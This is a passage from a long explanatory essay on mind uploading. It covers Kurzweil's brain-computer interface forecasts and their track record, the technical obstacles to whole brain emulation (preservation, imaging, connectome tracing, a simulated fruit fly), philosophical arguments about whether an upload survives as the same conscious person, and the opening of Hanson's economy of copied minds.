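The Stentrode comes closest to Kurzweil's route, since doctors insert it through the jugular vein. But it sits in a vessel about a thousand times wider than a capillary and picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Neuralink's threads get close enough to record individual neurons, but implanting them requires a hole in the skull, and in the first recipient a number of them pulled out of the brain within weeks. People with paralysis use both devices to control computers by trying to move. PRIMA sends signals in the other direction, turning camera images into pulses that stimulate the retina. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could see meaningfully better.

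These devices deal with intended movements and points of light, which scientists partly know how to translate. Kurzweil wants to connect the cloud to the upper levels of the neocortex, which handle abstract ideas. Nobody knows which neurons to stimulate, or in what pattern, to give someone the next step of a proof. The brain might learn to use its new layers with practice, as people with cochlear implants learn to make sense of crude electrical signals. But cochlear implants send their signals to a system that evolved to process sound, and no part of the brain evolved to receive ideas from a computer.

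The robots would also have to send a lot of data. The cerebral cortex, which includes the neocortex, contains about 16 billion neurons. If the robots reported a thousand times a second whether each one was firing, they would send 16 trillion bits a second, enough to fill 16,000 fast home internet connections. Compression would help a lot, because most neurons are silent most of the time. Distance is less of a problem, because a signal can travel to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back in about a hundredth of a second.

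Powering the robots may be harder. The brain runs on about 20 watts and tolerates little extra heat. If a billion robots shared two watts, each would have two billionths of a watt for sensing, stimulating and transmitting. The Bluetooth radio in an earphone uses about five million times as much while it transmits.

If a full link needs a billion channels, Neuralink's 1,024 would have to double twenty times. If the number of channels doubled every sixteen months, as computing per dollar does, the link would arrive in about 27 years, in the early 2050s. But Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, twenty doublings would take about 140 years.

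A link with far fewer channels might still be useful, since people already get a great deal out of AI through a screen and a keyboard. But a narrower connection makes the AI less like part of the person's own mind, which is what Kurzweil promises, and more like a very quick assistant.

Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineer the link, which could break the old trend. But then the date depends on how quickly AI can get results from living brains, and we can't infer much about that from the computing curve. If we apply Epoch AI's test, a billion AIs as good as the top human experts might well design such a robot in a year, but they would still have to put it in people and wait to see whether it caused strokes.

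### The record

Unlike most forecasters, Kurzweil has published a long list of dated predictions and then graded them. His 2010 review covers 147 predictions for 2009, all from a book he wrote in the 1990s. He scores 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning only a few years off, for a combined 86%. He counts another 17 as partly correct and three as wrong, and accuses critics of picking out the few failures.

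Kurzweil marks his own predictions generously. He counts devices in shirt pockets and iPods pinned to blouses as evidence for his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He also defends a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye by saying that some existed and he hadn't said they would be common. But in *Accelerating Intelligence* he had made the same forecast without that limit, writing that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and glasses and contact lenses would write displays directly onto our retinas.

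Even the number of predictions depends on how you divide the text. A version of his scorecard in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* splits the same book into 108 predictions and rates 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. According to the discussion in *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers who marked the 2009 predictions independently judged a little under a third clearly true. One volunteer complained about having to mark the prediction of "intelligent roads" for long journeys as false and then count the remark that local roads would stay conventional as a separate success.

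The forecasts for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers assessed 105 of them, about half of the verdicts were "false" and only about one in eight was "true". All the volunteers rejected a forecast that convincing virtual touch would be widely available. A commenter in *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that in both sets Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. For instance, carbon nanotube chips never arrived, but live captions and everyday machine translation did, though somewhat late.

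His best forecast is about AI. Since 1999 he has predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, while experts surveyed as late as 2018 expected human-level AI around 2060. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's own research and development, so 2029 now looks like an excellent guess and may even be too late.

Kurzweil was only partly right about the route. He expected scientists to scan the brain, work out how all its regions operate, and use those principles in software. Engineers instead trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text, without understanding the brain in nearly that much detail. But cheap computing mattered as much as he thought. Transpolitica objects that software breakthroughs, such as the sudden success of neural networks around 2012, don't follow smooth curves. Kurzweil can answer that the idea was old and needed better hardware. Frank Rosenblatt,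 who built an early neural network, told him in 1964 that adding more layers should make it far more capable, but computing took about half a century to become cheap enough to show that he was right.

The forecasts that depend on building new things in the physical world have much less support. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted that machines in the 2020s would make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and nobody has built one. According to Nautilus, he also expects that by the late 2020s vertical farms will make food much cheaper and 3D printing will end housing shortages. 3D printing can speed up construction, but it can't supply land or overcome local opposition to building.

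### Dates without institutions

Kurzweil gives precise dates, so his predictions are easier to check than Good's or Chalmers's. He has a bet on the Turing test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than usual. The 2024 book adds a nearer-term prediction that simple brain-computer interfaces will affect daily life about as much as smartphones within a decade. The 2045 forecast is harder to test because nobody has a scale for measuring a millionfold increase in intelligence.

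Kurzweil also describes daily life in more detail than his critics sometimes allow. In the 2005 book, people spend much of their time in virtual worlds, where they can take on other bodies and even choose a body for a romantic partner. In an invented conversation, a woman called Molly asks a machine from 2048 what will happen if she would rather stay as she is. It promises to be her devoted servant. Kurzweil, who also takes part, expects the machines to have great respect for their biological heritage, but doesn't explain why they would. Molly objects that she would be a "revered pet".

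Kurzweil says much less about institutions. Going by its table of contents, the 2005 book spends about four pages on work and more than twenty on the destiny of the cosmos. It replies briefly to critics who expect regulation and slow-moving institutions to obstruct progress. The 2024 book is better balanced, with a forty-page chapter on jobs.

Who owns the computers matters more in Kurzweil's vision than in most, because by the 2030s nearly all of a connected person's thinking would take place on remote machines. The table of contents of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes wormholes and Hawking radiation, but has no heading for who would own those machines or what would happen to a customer who stopped paying.

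## Whole brain emulation: how a mind would be uploaded

Kurzweil would attach computers to a living brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, went further in *Mind Children* (1988) and imagined a computer replacing the brain while the patient was awake. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The surgeon scans a thin layer of tissue and writes a program that behaves like the cells there. The patient holds a button that switches between the tissue and the program. When the patient can't notice any difference between the two, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, the patient is thinking on a computer, and the surgeon connects the computer to a new body.

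The button is a weaker test than it seems. If the layer stores most of the patient's knowledge of French, the patient will discover a faulty program only by trying to speak French during the operation. A faulty program might also make the patient worse at noticing faults.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, thought gradual replacement was unlikely to come first. The surgeon would have to scan a living, changing brain and connect to it seamlessly at a scale of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone who could do that could also take a dead brain apart and copy it, which is easier. Their roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, therefore concentrates on dead brains. It leaves aside whether the copy would be the same person.

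Sandberg and Bostrom also looked for ways to scan a living brain without harming it, and found nothing promising. Magnetic resonance imaging can't show details smaller than about 7.7 thousandths of a millimetre in living tissue, because water molecules drift during the scan. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 150 times thinner than that. Nanomachines like Kurzweil's might get close enough, but the fibre network to carry their signals would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the volume of blood in the brain, so it might obstruct the circulation.

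### What the roadmap assumes

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause its behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if you asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

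Filming a person's whole life wouldn't solve this. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime of such recordings would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and a copy would have to record each synapse's strength and which two neurons it joins.

The roadmap's most hopeful assumption is that nobody needs to understand how the brain produces thought. A programmer can run an old video game on a new computer by imitating the old machine's chips, without knowing the rules of the game. Similarly, an emulation needs a list of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If these are right, the emulation should have the original person's memories and personality.

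Whole brain emulation works only if there is a level of detail below which the particulars don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, because a program depends on whether each bit is 0 or 1, not on the path of each electron. Turbulent water lacks it because small swirls keep affecting large ones. If brains lack it too, emulation is infeasible, so the roadmap makes finding the right level one of its first milestones.

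It lists eleven candidates. Level 1 is a program that handles ideas and ignores neurons altogether, level 2 treats whole brain regions as units, and level 11 includes quantum effects in molecules. The roadmap doesn't estimate the processing power for these three. For the others, it gives these rough requirements for a human brain running at normal speed:

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations a second | Earliest year for $1 million |
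|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | the firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | voltages and currents in each part of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | also the concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | also proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
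| 8 | also the states of groups of proteins | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | also where in the cell those groups are | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The years are when enough processing power would be available, based on extending the trend for supercomputers (the earlier year in each row) or ordinary computers (the later year). The level 5 figure is based on splitting the neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments and doing a thousand operations on each, ten thousand times a second.

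Most people at the workshop guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. That is a wide range, because level 6 needs ten million times as much processing power as level 4. Moravec's estimate was much lower, at 10¹⁴ instructions a second, which a good AI chip now exceeds. He compared the retina with computer programs that process images, then scaled up to the whole brain.

Computing has cost more than the supercomputer trend implied. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The forecast missed by less than Frontier's price suggests, because the test requires more precise arithmetic than a model of neurons probably does, and AI chips do less precise arithmetic far more cheaply. An emulation could also run slowly. A machine with 10¹⁸ operations a second would need nearly three hours to emulate one second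 of thought at level 5, which is too slow for conversation but fast enough to test whether the model works.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals ten to twenty years earlier. They thought the most likely constraints were computing power and funding for scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider data a more fundamental limit than computing.

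### Preserving and imaging a brain

Neurons begin to break down within minutes of losing their blood supply, so an upload from a dead brain has to start with preservation. In 2015 researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine published a method called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the brain's proteins in place. They then add a high concentration of antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135 °C, so it becomes glassy without forming ice. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded the method a prize for a rabbit brain in 2016 and another for a pig brain in 2018, after inspecting electron microscope images of the connections between neurons.

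The fixative would kill a living patient, and the method works best if the fixative reaches the brain before circulation has been stopped for long. A company offering the method would therefore do best where doctors can legally help people die. In 2018 the start-up Nectome invited people to join a waiting list for a $10,000 deposit, and Sam Altman was one of those who paid.

Nobody has recovered a memory from a preserved brain, so it's uncertain how much of a person the method saves. In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues reported a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% thought that long-term memories depend mainly on which neurons connect and how strongly, which is encouraging for preservation. Their median estimate of the probability that a well-preserved brain could be enough for an emulation was around 40%, but individual answers varied widely.

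The next step is to cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The roadmap called for a resolution of 5 nanometres across the slice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at a coarser 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Compression can reduce this by a factor of up to 128, to around 20 million drives.

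Imaging is also slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume, so imaging one in five years would take more than 100,000 such microscopes.

Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells, which pushes the synapses far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. They can also attach glowing labels to particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't identify. One team used this method to image a cube of mouse cortex about a tenth of a millimetre wide in six and a half hours. At that speed, a single microscope would take almost 900,000 years to image a human brain, and 180,000 microscopes would take five years. If each cost $200,000, like another expansion system in the 2025 report,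 the microscopes alone would cost $36 billion.

### Tracing the connections

The next step is to turn the images into a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Software follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A single error can matter a lot, because joining two fibres that only touch gives one neuron all of the other's connections.

The first nearly complete connectome, from 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. It took 15 years. The researchers traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, and pieced the map together from several different worms. By 2025, neuroscientists had got this far with the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover:

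| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | about ten maps of the brain or its main part | about 150 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | about 80,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | whole brain mapped | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
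| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | about 100 with one probe |

Even the mapped cubic millimetres are mostly unchecked. The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included only 104 that people had fully corrected. Correcting each one took an expert more than three and a half hours. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

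Better software has made tracing much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the 1986 worm map cost $16,500 in 2025 money, counting everything from preparing the tissue to correcting the map. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 a neuron. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion, more than a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. The real cost today would be higher, because mammals' neurons are bigger and branch in more complicated ways than a zebrafish larva's.

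Mapping a human brain for $100 billion, well under half of what the Apollo programme cost in today's money, would require a price of about $1.16 per neuron. The price fell 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, halving about every five years. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach $1.16 around 2059. This is a crude forecast based on two prices for two different animals, and one good invention could bring the date forward by decades.

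A mouse connectome would cost $1 billion if the cost per neuron fell to about $14, a smaller fall than a human connectome needs. Zanichelli and colleagues think a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and billions of dollars. The largest American effort they describe is a five-year, $150 million programme that the National Institutes of Health announced in 2023. Changes in funding priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected its best-known project. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They suggest that a working mouse emulation would probably attract the huge investments that a human one needs.

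Uploading a person also requires a map of that person's own brain. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, even though their neurons are in nearly the same places. So a map of one human brain would be very useful to science, but it wouldn't help much with copying anyone else's.

### Why a wiring map is not yet an emulation

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation straight away. By then, scientists had had a map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* for more than twenty years, but they still can't reproduce the worm's full behaviour. A lack of computing power can't be the reason, because the worm's nervous system is so small.

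A simple equation for a neuron shows what the map leaves out:

τ·dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wᵢ·sᵢ(t)

V is the neuron's voltage and V₀ is its value at rest. Each signal sᵢ(t) arrives from another neuron, and the weight wᵢ is the strength of that connection. Positive weights raise the voltage and negative weights lower it. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back.

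The connectome shows which neurons belong in the sum, and the number of synapses between two neurons roughly indicates the size of the weight. It doesn't directly provide τ, the threshold or the exact weights. Electron microscope images often don't even show clearly whether a weight is positive or negative, and with the wrong sign, an emulated neuron would inhibit a neuron it should excite.

The equation may also be too simple. Many of the worm's neurons send graded signals and don't fire at all. Neurons also release chemicals that spread to cells they have no synapse with. Researchers stimulated individual worm neurons and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't go where the wiring map predicted, partly because of these chemicals. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one type of these chemicals, and no worm simulation in the 2025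 report includes them. Synapses also change as an animal learns, so an emulation without rules for that change might have the person's old memories but be unable to form new ones.

One remedy is to record living neurons and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. Researchers usually record neurons by making them glow when they are active. They can now image most of a zebrafish larva's brain, but only about once a second, and a neuron can fire many times between images. In mice, light scatters too much to show individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that any foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a mouse brain, let alone a human one.

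Different combinations of weights and thresholds can produce the same activity, so a model that matches the recordings may still be wrong. Its errors would show only in situations the recordings didn't cover. Researchers can rule out some of the wrong combinations by switching particular neurons on or off and watching what changes.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small animals. Researchers would record neural activity in a fly or fish, map the same animal's brain, and learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins. They could then apply the same rules to mouse or human brains, whose activity nobody can fully record. Google researchers and colleagues have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and expect to publish a map of the same fish's brain. If rules learned from some fish can't predict the neural activity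 of another, they are unlikely to work for human brains.

Researchers have already run a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses, though the real brain has at least 100 trillion. Another model covers only the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and took nearly ten minutes of supercomputer time to simulate each second. These models show that computers can simulate networks of roughly this size. But their designers had no synapse-level map of a human brain to work from, so the models don't reproduce any particular person's brain.

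### A body, a world and a fly

An emulated brain with no body would get no sensations and have nothing to move. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a realistic body would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and convincing surroundings several times as many. Together, that is less than a thousandth of what the brain needs at level 4. Sight and sound are the easiest to simulate because video games have already driven the development of the technology. Eating is harder because flavour depends on smell and texture as well as taste, so the program might have to model half-chewed food in detail. A new upload might also have to learn to walk. Sandberg and Bostrom thought crude surroundings would be enough for testing, but that a person who lived there for long might find them confining.

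In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to a virtual body. The title of Human Progress' article, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, was bolder still. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest.

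Eon used an existing model of a real fly's wiring, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each neuron follows an equation much like the one above. The signs of the weights come from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. Philip Shiu, who led the work on this model, is on Eon's team and co-wrote the 2025 report. His group adjusted only one number, which scales all the weights together, and took the other values from earlier studies. The model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right (Human Progress gives the figure as 95%), such as which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. This is impressive evidence that wiring alone explains a good deal, though the tests focused on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and grooming.

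The body is also modelled on a real fly, using an X-ray scan, but for its walking Eon used software that other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. The brain model controls this software through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Two of them steer, another sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the movement. The simulated fly also has a detailed model of the visual system, but Eon describes its effect as "somewhat 'decorative'", because what the fly sees hardly changes what it does.

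Eon compares these few neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, from which you can predict a lot about where the car will go without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how little of the fly's behaviour comes from the copied brain. The brain model controls when the fly turns, grooms or eats, and the trained software coordinates its six legs so that it doesn't fall over. The walking is a simulation by the roadmap's definitions. Scrambling the connections and seeing how much worse the fly behaves would be one way to measure the brain's contribution, but Eon doesn't report such a test.

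Research on real flies also gives reasons for doubt. Eon itself cites work showing that command neurons recruit many others rather than acting separately. Three months after the video, *Nature* published a map of how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map challenges the idea of centralised control of behaviour and suggests that many local circuits coordinate it together. A model that covers only the brain and relies on trained software for the rest leaves out many of those circuits.

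The model also simulates little or no hunger, hormone activity or learning, and Eon says it doesn't prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. It is not an upload of an individual fly. The roadmap proposed a good test of individual uploading, in which researchers train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training. Flies would suit this test well because they can learn, and even genetically identical flies have lasting habits, such as a preference for turning left. If an emulation of a left-turning fly also turned left without being programmed to, that would be much better evidence of uploading than grooming behavior that flies share.

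Some of the tests would be harder to apply to a human emulation. The roadmap counts an individual emulation as successful if its activity resembles the original brain's more closely than any other brain's. Scientists can't record enough of a living human brain to check this neuron by neuron, so they would have to rely on the emulation's memories and behavior. Friends and relatives might be the best judges, but as the diary example shows, a good imitation could fool them for a long time.

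### How soon, and whether AI comes first

The neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey were much less optimistic than Sandberg and Bostrom. Their median estimates for the first emulations were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Neuroscientists know how hard each step is, but they aren't experts on how much AI might speed up the work.

AI forecasters are considering much earlier dates for superintelligence. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely it is before 2029, but even if it took twenty years longer, it would probably come before the first human upload. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation, and it now looks almost certain to do so.

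AI could make emulation arrive much sooner than the survey suggests. It already does most of the tracing, and the latest methods have cut important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more. Zanichelli and colleagues think this makes it affordable to map whole cubic millimetres of mammal brain. If AI could do all the corrections, computing would replace the 150 million years of expert work. AI might also be good at learning how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, since this requires finding patterns in very large datasets.

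The data still have to come from real brains, because even a superintelligence can't deduce a person's synapses without looking at them. Somebody has to build the microscopes, slice the tissue and run experiments on living animals. With robot labour as abundant as in Binder's solar power design, building 180,000 microscopes may not take long. The experiments can run in parallel, and worms and flies are cheap and live for only weeks or months. Finding out which details matter in a human brain could take longer, because experiments on flies can't show whether an emulation has kept human traits such as a person's sense of humour.

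A plausible guess is that human emulation would take years or a few decades after superintelligence, rather than the century neuroscientists expect without it. It could also be impossible, if there is no scale separation at a level computers can handle. A superintelligence would probably find that out sooner than we would.

The benefits people can hope for from uploading depend on whether emulation or superintelligence comes first. Kurzweil hoped that humans could keep up with machine intelligence as it grew. If emulation requires superintelligence, uploads will arrive too late for that, and people will be able to upload only if whoever or whatever controls the AI decides to devote the AI's time and machinery to them.

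## Life as an upload: personal identity and Hanson's economy of copied minds

Even if somebody gets the AI's time and machinery, and a computer ends up running a mind with their memories and sense of humour, it isn't obvious that they have survived. Whether they have may depend on the method of uploading, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguished three. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to scan it, as in the roadmap's plan for preserved brains. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece while the person is alive, as Moravec's robot surgeon does. In Chalmers's version, tiny devices each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place. Non-destructive uploading copies the brain and leaves it unharmed, which nobody knows how to do.

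Chalmers asked separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. An atom-for-atom duplicate of your body would presumably be as conscious as you are, but if someone killed you, the duplicate's survival wouldn't bring you back.

### One per cent a month

To argue that a person can survive uploading, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After one month the man, Dave, is surely still Dave. If he is the same person at the end of every month as at the start, then the fully artificial Dave after 100 months is also the same person, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who thinks the process kills Dave has to say which month does it. Chalmers can repeat the argument with smaller pieces, down to single neurons, which people lose all the time without dying.

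The next step is to speed the process up. If Dave can survive it over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over 100 hours or 100 seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

A critic could compare the first step to the argument that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Dave might survive by degrees, almost completely after the first month and hardly at all by the last. Chalmers answers that we would then also die gradually in ordinary life, since our brains replace much of their matter over the years.

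The last step, from seconds to an instant, is easier to attack. In gradual replacement, each new part works alongside old ones before those are replaced, but destructive uploading has no such overlap. A ship whose owner replaces the planks one at a time arguably remains the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He would happily upload gradually but would hesitate to do it destructively. Sandberg and Bostrom, however, expected destructive uploading to come first.

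### One original and two copies

The main argument against surviving an upload comes from duplication. Suppose technicians scan a woman called Anna on Monday without harming her, and start two copies, called Bea and Cleo. All three remember walking into the clinic and saving the $300,000 in Anna's bank account. On Tuesday Bea hears that an old friend has died, while Cleo spends the day on a virtual beach and doesn't know about the death.

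Bea and Cleo are now two people. If both were Anna, they would be the same person, so at most one of them can be Anna. Bea has no better claim than Cleo, since both came from the same file, and the woman who walked out of the clinic has a better claim than either. Most people would say she is Anna and should keep the money.

Now suppose the scan kills Anna. Bea is still made from the same file and runs on the same hardware as in the first case. If she wasn't Anna when the scan was harmless, it is hard to see how Anna's death could make her Anna.

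Closest-continuer theories try to explain how by holding that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. While Anna is alive, that being is Anna herself. If she dies and the technicians start only Bea, Anna survives as Bea. If they start Cleo as well, the two copies tie, and on the usual version of the theory Anna survives as neither. Whether Anna is alive then depends on whether a technician starts a second copy. Defenders can point out that other facts about people also depend on who else exists, since a prince is heir to the throne only if he has no older brother. But a prince who loses his place in the succession still exists, and on this theory Anna would not.

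### What has to continue

According to psychological views of identity, a person continues as long as their memories, plans and character keep growing out of earlier ones in the right way. This explains why people imagine waking up wherever their mind goes, and it makes uploading look like survival. But Bea and Cleo both meet this condition, which is a problem for these views.

On biological views, a person is a living organism, or at least a living brain. Duplication is then no puzzle, because only the woman in the clinic was ever Anna. Gradual replacement is harder to explain, because Dave goes on talking and planning while his biology disappears. A biological theorist's best reply is that a living brain renews itself by building new molecules from food, whereas the circuits replace it without joining any living process. The lack of a precise moment of death needn't matter much either,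 since Dave could be clearly dead by the end without one, just as night falls without an exact second when it begins.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about psychological connection rather than identity. In one thought experiment, surgeons transplant the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with the patient's memories. If only one transplant had worked, we would say the patient had survived, and it would be strange if the success of the other one killed them. Yet the patient can't be identical to two people, whereas psychological connection can hold with both at once. On this view, if the scan kills Anna, she still has in Bea and Cleo nearly everything that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply to the duplication argument.

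Parfit's view would be hard for Anna to accept. Suppose she survives the scan, and an hour later a doctor arrives with a lethal injection and the news that Bea and Cleo are doing well. Few people would find that comforting. Parfit's followers can say that she loses only an hour, as a sedated patient may forget the hour before an operation, and that her terror comes from a mistaken belief about what she is. They may be right, but a court still couldn't use Parfit's view to decide who gets the $300,000.

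In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker takes a position in between. He argues that uploading preserves the person as a type but not as a particular instance, much as a novel survives when someone burns one copy. He thinks uploading could still be worthwhile.

Philosophers disagree about whether you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that you would survive, and 31% thought that you would die. The disagreement matters less to someone who is dying anyway, because a person with a week to live risks only that week in a destructive upload, while a healthy thirty-year-old could lose fifty years.

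### Whether the upload would be conscious

Functionalists think that anything organised in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of, while biological theorists think that consciousness requires living tissue. They disagree about whether a simulated mind is like a simulated rainstorm, which makes nobody wet, or like a simulated calculator, which really does add.

Chalmers uses gradual replacement here too. Since the circuits do exactly what the old neurons did, Dave behaves and talks as he always has. If he loses consciousness along the way, it might vanish all at once, but then a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. Or it might fade, so that halfway through, Dave might see the world in grey while sincerely insisting that the colours are as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone thinking normally could be so wrong about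 their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would remain.

People can be very wrong about their own experience, though. Patients with Anton syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. Unlike Dave, they behave in ways that reveal the mistake, such as walking into furniture. More importantly, Dave would say the same words whether or not he was conscious, because the circuits, by assumption, produce the same behaviour. His testimony therefore can't settle the matter, and neither can the button in Moravec's operation. Chalmers predicts that once people have partly uploaded friends who act normally, almost nobody will doubt that those friends are conscious. He is probably right, but an unconscious copy would convince its friends just as well.

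Functionalists can reply that we judge other humans by their behaviour too, and that nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness any better than they can explain how chips might. That makes functionalism the more plausible view, but a person who chose a destructive upload would die if it were wrong.

### Minds that cannot be copied

Bea and Cleo can exist only if brains can be copied. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explored the possibility that they can't. He began with the problems copying would cause. If you could fax yourself to Mars, somebody would have to decide what to do with the original on Earth, and you might not agree to go if the original would be painlessly shot. He acknowledged that such puzzles are no evidence against copying, since nothing guarantees that the world is free of them.

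His physical argument relies on the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out any machine for perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. Chaotic processes in the brain might amplify tiny quantum details until they affect whether a neuron fires. If so, no scan could capture everything that influences Anna's choices, and Bea would be an imitation whose decisions differed from Anna's in ways nobody could predict. This argument doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer, and Aaronson thinks it isn't one.

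The obvious objection is that Anna survives a cup of coffee, which changes her brain far more than these details do. If her memories and character are in her synapses, the missing details might matter no more than static on a phone line. Aaronson replies that static has known statistics, so a random number generator could replace it. He means uncertainty to which nobody could assign reliable odds, and he suspects that free will requires it. He is sceptical of the whole picture himself, but it could be refuted by showing that outsiders can predict people's choices as accurately as they can predict a computer with a random number generator.

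### Hanson's ems

The economist Robin Hanson mostly puts these questions aside. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asks what society would be like if uploads, which he calls "ems", were cheap. He assumes that this happens within about a century, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody can redesign minds beyond modest tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. He then applies standard findings from economics, physics and other fields to everything from city planning to swearing.

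Hanson can describe an economy of uploaded minds, or ems, without settling what survival is, because employers will choose workers whose view of survival suits the job. Many em jobs involve making a copy for a short task and then deleting it. Ems who regard this as death will refuse, so employers will instead copy those who, much as Parfit's followers would, regard it as forgetting an afternoon. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, points out in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that whether these ems are right hardly matters to the economy.

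### An accountant's wages

An invented example shows why Hanson expects low wages. Suppose human accountants earn $40 an hour, and employers want a million of them at that wage and twice as many whenever the wage halves. An em can do the same work at the same speed, and its hardware, power and cooling cost $4 an hour.

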